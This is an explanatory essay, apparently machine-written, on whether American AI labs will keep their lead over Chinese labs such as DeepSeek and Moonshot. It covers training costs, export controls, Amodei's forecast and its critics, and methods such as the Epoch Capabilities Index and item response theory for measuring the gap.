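# Whether Western AI models will stay ahead of Chinese models when both use the same training techniques

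## The models, the labs and the DeepSeek releases of January 2025

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the American models have so far been ahead. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the best Chinese models still trailed the best American ones by several months or more.

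In January 2025 the lead had looked much less secure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on several tests, and it had reported that training the underlying model cost less than $6 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and researchers at the policy institute RAND replied that American labs would keep their lead by using the same efficient methods with far more computing power. Almost two years of evidence now bear on that forecast.

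A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, for example, would not qualify today. Most frontier models are large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

### How a lab trains a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers in two main stages.

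In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. DeepSeek's V3 model was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Pre-training has usually taken most of the computing power used in training. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions or working through a long problem.

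Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards success. DeepSeek described this process in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the program sampled 16 answers from the model and scored them by fixed rules. It rewarded a mathematics answer for matching the known solution and a piece of code for passing a set of tests. It then subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. After the adjustment, the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The program then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the right ones more likely.

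If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore works much better on a base model that is already strong, as the research group Epoch AI noted in its analysis of DeepSeek's work. In DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, 10,400 steps of RL raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage used no worked solutions written by people. As training went on, the model's answers also grew much longer, and it checked and revised earlier steps more.

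### Compute and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works backwards to correct the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only 37 billion of them. Epoch AI multiplied 6 by those 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens and arrived at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

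Models improve fairly smoothly with more compute. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that American labs have built their strategy on "scaling laws", the empirical finding that performance improves predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. Returns diminish, so each generation of models needs ever more compute for a modest gain. The improvement is smooth on measures such as the error in predicting text. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance in this narrow sense from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in practice, which may appear abruptly.

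A lab can also improve its models by raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. This efficiency has risen fast. Pilz and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training a program to classify its images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only about $5 by 2021.

Better algorithms account for only part of that fall, because chips became cheaper too. Pilz and colleagues cite trends in which the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years and the compute needed for this task halved every nine months. Over four years, that makes hardware about four times cheaper and algorithms about 40 times more efficient. Together, these gains would cut the price by a factor of about 160, close to the actual factor of about 200. Language models have followed a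 similar course. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given performance has a compute multiplier of two. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, and it predicts a model's quality better than raw compute does. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, used around twice as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this to algorithmic progress, since Llama lacked many of V3's design improvements.

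### The labs, their weights and the chip controls

Nine labs matter most for the comparison.

| Lab | Home | Main models | Weights of its best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT, o1 | Closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
| Google | United States, with DeepMind in London | Gemini | Closed |
| DeepSeek | China | V3, R1, V4 | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
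| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | Mostly open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mixed |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance | Mostly closed |
| MiniMax | China | M series, Hailuo | Mostly open |

"Western" here means mostly American. Google DeepMind has a large staff in London, but no lab based elsewhere in the West has had a model at the frontier. Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, are also American.

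The last column shows who can obtain a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, though the developer usually keeps the training data private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Most top American models are closed and many top Chinese ones are open, as Chan told the committee, but there are exceptions. In spring 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai each kept new models closed because their teams need to make money, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. ByteDance has published comparatively little, although its Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

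Labs have since moved back towards openness. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a model from its flagship Max tier for the first time, and Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Meta planned to do the same with its flagship. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July. It ranked third on the tests of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party and present open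 weights as a national achievement.

Chinese labs, unlike American ones, have limited access to advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls, which restrict sales abroad, on these chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most labs train on, then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with the computing power of the restricted H100 but slower links between chips.

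According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing performance but enough memory bandwidth to be useful for running finished models. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before any of these rules existed, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has still called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

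### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. It performed at a level close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the general-purpose models OpenAI and Anthropic offered at the time. V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude. V3 did better than both models in competition mathematics and worse than Claude at repairing real software.

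The cost attracted more attention than the scores. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek measured training in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, completed in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which put the cost of the total 2.788 million hours at $5.576 million. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.8 million GPU hours, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which looked like a weaker model.

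The arithmetic gives little support to some observers' suspicion that DeepSeek understated V3's training cost. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about 55 days, the cluster would have run at about 23% of its theoretical speed, a mediocre rate, and Epoch AI considered the reported cost, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3's dimensions and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train, but its cost was in line with what was already known about scaling.

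The $5.6 million covers a single successful training run. DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The excluded spending is large at every lab for which figures exist. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, it spent about $25 million to $60 million on research compute for V3. This is only a rough guide, because the ratios cover all the models a lab produced in a year, and V3 was one model.

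The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Their estimate covers chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and that the two use for trading and serving customers as well as for research. It therefore includes much more than V3's final training run, which is all that the $5.6 million figure covers. A fair comparison is between final runs, as in Willison's, and on that basis V3 was cheap.

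### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which adds RL to V3's base model. The earlier R1-Zero had reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on several thousand readable examples, and added further rounds of fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek aimed to match the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

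| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself and took o1's from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. o1 led on six of the eleven scores available for both models. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, since a lab tends to publish benchmarks on which its own model does well, but judged the two comparable for most uses. It also estimated from V3's base model that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in the efficiency of its methods.

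DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at only $294,000, for 147,000 GPU hours. It did not publish this figure until September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. The $294,000 excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. DeepSeek charged users $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margins, and thought a more efficient model might explain some of it.

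On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss ever for a US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported falls at other chip companies, from nearly 8% at ASML to over 19% at Broadcom. The sell-off made sense if cheaper training meant that AI companies would need fewer chips. Some people in Washington took the same news as proof that the export controls had backfired and should be dropped. RAND's Lin and Heim argued instead that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the controls and that the government should close them.

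## The forecast and the premises it rests on

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on his personal website. He argued that DeepSeek's releases had made restrictions on chip exports to China more important. His forecast about American and Chinese models is one step in that argument, and it starts from three patterns in how AI models improve.

### Scaling, cheaper training and a new training stage

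Amodei began with scaling laws, which he illustrated with invented numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending would add 20 percentage points.

Better methods shift the whole curve, so with a compute multiplier of two, a lab reaches 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, frontier labs often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10. He expected labs to put the savings into better models, spending as much as before or more, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

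On his illustrative curve, a multiplier of two adds about six points at any budget. A lab with $100 million would move from 60% to 66%, and a lab with $10 million from 40% to 46%, so the richer lab would still be 20 points ahead. The forecast applies this reasoning to two countries.

The kind of training labs scale up also changes sometimes. From 2020 to 2023 it was mostly pre-training. In 2024 labs began using RL to teach models to reason at length before answering. They were still spending so little on RL that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Any lab with a strong base model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply, which is how Amodei explained why R1 came close to o1.

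He called this moment a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly. Labs were already trying to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then to billions, and he thought far fewer companies could match each other at that scale. This part of the forecast is easy to test, because if Chinese labs kept matching American reasoning models long after RL budgets had grown, the low cost of early RL could not explain it.

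### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3's final training run but denied that it was a break with the past. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about twofold worse on the scaling curve than the leading American models, meaning that an American lab could have built a model as good as V3 for half what those models cost. Together, these two factors mean that a V3 exactly on trend would cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier.

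With V3 at $5.6 million, that implies the American model cost about $45 million. Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost less than $45 million, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted.

The fourfold rate is a guess, but other figures support it. His team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he thought progress had since become much faster. RAND's Lin and Heim cite a figure that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Cheaper hardware, at the two-year doubling rate, adds a factor of 1.4 a year, for a combined factor of about 4.

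The time span is more doubtful, because Amodei's calculation uses a full year, yet he put Sonnet's training only seven to ten months before V3's. Over that period, a fourfold annual rate gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and the on-trend difference in cost falls from 8 times to between 4.5 and 6.3 times. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million. That still fits "a few $10M's", but by a smaller margin, and only Anthropic knows the actual cost.

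Konstantin Pilz and Heim reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* (Just Security, February 2025). They used current cloud prices and the usual rate of progress to estimate that a final training run for a model at GPT-4's level should cost about $3 million. DeepSeek had spent nearly twice that on V3. The comparison is rough because V3 was better than the original GPT-4, but it gives no sign of a sudden drop in costs.

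Amodei credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances. It had improved the handling of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text, and had pushed the mixture-of-experts design further than before. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost. He expected American labs to show it soon too, more through their own research than by copying DeepSeek. He also expected labs in both countries to soon use any DeepSeek advances that American labs lacked to train models costing billions of dollars.

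### The two worlds of 2026–2027

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027, most likely. He thought building it would take millions of chips and cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, and much less certain that China would.

If China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, a world he called "bipolar". He feared that China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not obtain the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, a world he called "unipolar". He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He argued that well-enforced export controls would determine which world came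 about.

Amodei's prediction of an American lead therefore depends on China's supply of chips, which is also why the near-tie of January 2025 did not trouble him. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H800 and H20), worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many, and labs with similar resources should produce similar models. He expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

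In an interview with ChinaTalk a week later, Amodei said the largest American lead he could imagine was about two years. He wanted the United States to aim for it, partly so that American labs could spend some of that time making their systems safe. Even that would require the labs to stop China from stealing their models for two years, which he called "quite challenging".

Anthropic restated the forecast in May 2026 with more conditions. Its *2028* (2026) again describes two possible worlds, now set in 2028. In the better one for the United States, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Anthropic argued that to reach this world, governments must stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese labs from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curb distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei's 2025 essay had taken no position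 on distillation, but by 2026 Anthropic regarded it as one of the main reasons Chinese labs had stayed close.

### What Lin and Heim added

Lin and Heim published their commentary a week after Amodei's essay. They wrote that a lab with a more efficient method can either reproduce an existing capability with less compute or reach a more advanced one with the compute it already has. Heim had modelled these two effects formally with Pilz and Brown in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could pursue more advanced capabilities on a much larger scale than DeepSeek, since each had access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. That implies a wider gap in resources than Amodei's factor of two to three. If the gap was already wider, R1's results are harder to explain by similar resources.

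Lin and Heim mainly add that compute also matters outside the final training run. Labs find new methods by trying many ideas and discarding most of them, so a lab with more chips can try more. It can also serve more users and have its models generate more training data. Models can improve by working through problems repeatedly, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 also give better answers when they can use more compute on each question.

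In 2026, Anthropic extended the point about experiments, arguing that if more compute leads to more discoveries, a lead in compute also becomes a lead in methods. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that methods soon reach both sides. An experiment gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals learn the result, so if results leak within weeks, American labs pay for experiments that help everyone.

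Lin and Heim also answered the argument that a shortage of chips had made DeepSeek more inventive. If scarcity produced better ideas, they wrote, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they do not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of chips, because the companies with the most chips also have the most money and staff. Lin and Heim argued more convincingly that scarcity may push a lab to look for efficient methods, but also limits how many it can test and how far it can scale up the ones that work.

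### The five premises

Neither commentary sets out the argument as a list. Reduced to its parts, it has five premises:

1. Efficient training methods reach labs in both countries fairly quickly.
2. Neither side gains much more from these methods than the other.
3. Western labs have considerably more compute.
4. More compute produces more capable models.
5. The Western lead in compute lasts.

The forecast could hold even if premise 1, that methods spread between labs, were false. If American labs kept their best methods secret, their lead would be larger. This premise's failure would undermine the forecast only if Chinese labs had important methods that American labs could not learn, which is unlikely while Chinese labs publish so much.

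Equal benefit is a stronger assumption. Some methods help the poorer lab more. For example, Amodei told ChinaTalk that some training methods got around the H800's slow links, and a lab with unrestricted chips has little need for these methods. Distillation also favours the lab that is behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Other methods may be useful only on very large clusters, which would favour the richer lab.

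Heim himself gave the best reason to doubt that a lead in compute must produce better models. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, first published in April 2025, he predicted that China would probably match American models before the end of the year, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much compute. He compared chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or sell them everywhere. Even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China could gather enough compute for a few important projects.

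Premises 3 and 4 therefore need to refer to the same compute. A country's total stock of chips limits how many labs can compete, how many experiments they run and how many customers they serve, but the quality of the best model depends more directly on how much compute one lab can put into it. Heim thought the shortage might affect individual models more as training clusters grew. A Chinese lab might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, along with more electricity and harder engineering.

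Whether the lead lasts depends on governments and chipmakers as much as on AI labs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that preserving the lead would require the United States to prevent large-scale smuggling and to stop Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing a viable alternative to American chips. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to be over by 2030 at the latest.

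### Three strengths of the forecast

People who say that American labs will "stay ahead" may mean any of three things, and the evidence against each is different.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Western labs come first | A Western lab reaches each new level of capability before any Chinese lab | A Chinese model that is clearly better overall than every Western model of its date |
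| The lag is steady | Chinese labs reach each level after roughly the same number of months | A lag that clearly shrinks or grows over several generations of models |
| The lag grows | The number of months increases | A lag that stays flat or shrinks over several generations |

The weakest claim is that Western models will come first, since a lead of two weeks would be enough to make it true. A Chinese win on a single test would not refute it. For example, R1 narrowly beat o1 on the AIME, but that did not make it the better model overall.

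A Western lead in compute keeps the lag steady only if the ratio between the two sides' compute stays roughly the same, or if something else makes up for the change. For the lag to lengthen, the ratio must grow, or the leaders must gain some advantage that builds on itself, such as AI systems that speed up their own development.

Amodei's unipolar world depends on the Chinese lag growing. He put V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, and a gap of that size would not leave one side alone with transformative AI for long. Anthropic's 2026 scenario also depends on the American lead growing, from what Anthropic then estimated as "at least several months" to one or two years. Lin and Heim claimed only that having more chips gave American companies a significant edge. Heim later predicted that Chinese models would match Western ones, which is compatible with Western labs coming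 first but rules out a steady lag, at least for 2025.

Whether a change in the lag counts for or against Amodei's forecast depends on what happened to the supply of chips. If the United States let China buy millions of advanced chips and Chinese labs then caught up, Amodei would have been right about the bipolar world. The strongest evidence against him would be a lag that closed while the export controls held and the compute gap widened, because a larger supply of chips could not explain it.

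### The case against the forecast

Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed that having more chips was Amodei's biggest advantage, so it was natural for him to press it. *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, an essay from early 2025, said that Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model and charged some of the highest prices in the industry. It also wrongly accused Amodei of disputing the $6 million figure. He accepted the figure but disputed what people compared it with.

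This interest is a good reason to check his numbers. He is the main source for Sonnet's training cost and V3's position on the curve. The rest of the argument does not depend on his word, and Lin and Heim, who do not sell AI models, reached much the same conclusion from public data.

Six months after Amodei's essay, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) wrote in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* that China now had a path to overtake the United States. He agreed that American models were still ahead but thought China had more momentum. American labs guard their methods, so knowledge moves between them slowly, mostly when one hires another's staff at great expense. Chinese labs release their weights, undercut each other's prices and poach each other's employees, and Ng expected this harsh competition to produce strong companies.

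Ng also took Huawei's progress seriously. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 weaker chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 stronger ones. He compared this with China's car industry, which had struggled to match Western petrol cars and then moved ahead by focusing on electric ones. He did not claim to know whether Huawei's approach would work.

Ng gave no date or probability, which makes his forecast hard to score. His argument about openness helps explain how Chinese labs might catch up, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to take the lead, because American labs can read the same papers and download the same weights while keeping much of what they discover private. The argument about chips challenges Amodei's forecast more directly, because the compute lead would not last if Huawei could supply Chinese labs with enough chips.

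A Chinese engineer, unnamed in the English translation, wrote a rebuttal to Amodei that circulated widely among AI developers in China. Many of them thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, which published the translation. The engineer agreed with Amodei that V3 was a predictable step, saying that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have built it in 2024 or 2025 by following a known path. The engineer added that such a team could have reached R1-Zero's level without OpenAI's data, because the underlying research was public.

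The engineer concluded from this that controls could change the pace of AI development but not its outcome. The engineer argued that AI resembled energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, and that no country would be able to monopolise it or shut another out. This forecast is compatible with a Western lead of many years and does not imply that China will lead. Amodei himself had said that he could not imagine a gap of more than about two years.

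They disagree about how much a temporary lead is worth. A two-year lead could be decisive if AI transforms military and economic power within a few years, as Amodei expected, but it would matter little if AI takes decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued for slow change in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that the decisive date had moved back from 2026–2027 in Amodei's essay to 2028 in Anthropic's paper, and objected that many futures are possible between the two presented.

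Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than Ng. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He cited China's cheaper energy and looser regulation. Within hours he backtracked and said that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*. Nvidia sells the chips that the controls restrict, so Huang has at least as much at stake as Amodei.

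Some of the people building China's models were less confident than Ng or Huang. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives at the summit blamed the gap on export controls and limited computing capacity, and said that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger. They have a reason to stress the shortage because they would benefit from looser controls, but few companies gain by telling customers that their products will probably stay behind.

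## How the gap between models is measured

Two of the three versions of the forecast concern how many months Chinese labs lag. Researchers have to infer that number from test scores and release dates, and their estimates can differ widely. In spring 2026, estimates for one DeepSeek model ranged from about two months to about eight.

### Scores, dates and domains

A model can be "ahead" because it scores higher on a test, because its country reached a given score earlier, or because it is better at one kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of how much these measures can differ. In July 2026 it ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, a site where users compare models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

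On hacking tasks, however, the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The assessment comes from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills and none tested cybersecurity or the handling of long documents. A different selection of benchmarks could easily have changed the counts.

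### Turning scores into months

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current performance. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current performance. Most published figures are backward-looking because the lag can be calculated from past data alone, while the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

The backward-looking lag and the forward-looking gap are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some scale and gains 2 points a month, while the follower gains 1. The leader had the follower's current score four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current score. Amodei's unipolar world depends on the forward-looking gap, because that is how long one side would have a capability to itself. The backward-looking lag understates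 this period if the leader is improving faster.

Labs release models weeks or months apart, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese model being compared. Analysts can instead estimate the lag as a range, using the release dates of the nearest weaker and nearest stronger American models. scaling01 put K3 at about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

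The other method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gave a gap of 6.1 months. A trend line uses many releases and shows whether the gap is changing, but it also smooths out real jumps, so if K3 was one, the line understates it.

Extending the trend line for Chinese models gave a forward-looking gap of 11 months (uncertainty range about 9 to 14) to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 for selected organisations only. The central estimate is nearly twice the backward-looking lag, and the projection assumes that past rates of progress continue.

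Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model available and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one ECI point better. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, had passed that score by more than one point on 16 April, so the lag was about seven and a half months.

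Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It is therefore unusually short on the day of a major Chinese release. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, a range that includes the scores of both o3-mini, released in January 2025, and GPT-5, released that August.

### How item response theory combines many tests

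Averaging raw scores works badly when tests differ in difficulty and not every model has taken the same ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses its simplest form:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance is 73% if θ is one unit higher than δ, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer program searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Tasks that only strong models solve get high values of δ, and models that solve those tasks get high values of θ.

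The formula is simpler when written in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Under this formula, the ratio between two models' odds is therefore the same on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI converts θ into ratings on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as in chess. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Each rating has a margin of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the factor could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

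A fourteenfold difference in odds can be a large or small difference in percentage points, depending on how likely V4 Pro is to solve the task. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 61% chance. If V4 Pro's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's would be 93%, and if V4 Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's would be 99%.

The ratio also looks smaller across a whole benchmark, because both models solve its easiest tasks and fail its hardest. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's.

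### How the main indexes differ

The ECI builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models and benchmarks on one scale in a similar way. It adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 ECI points would rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, so ECI points have no fixed conversion into odds.

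Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

CAISI bases its statistical fit on results for individual tasks, from tests it runs itself, and gives equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Epoch AI bases its fit on whole-benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and the fit determines how much each benchmark counts. CAISI's results therefore depend heavily on its choice of domains, while Epoch AI's depend on which benchmarks exist and which models have been tested on them. Both methods give each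 model a single number, which poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure that combines about ten tests, using weights its makers choose. scaling01 calculated that agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of the total, and objected that the index doesn't account for how difficult each test is. The index may still be a good guide to everyday usefulness.

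On this index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The model and the bracketing method were the same, so the choice of index alone changed the estimated gap by a factor of three or more.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

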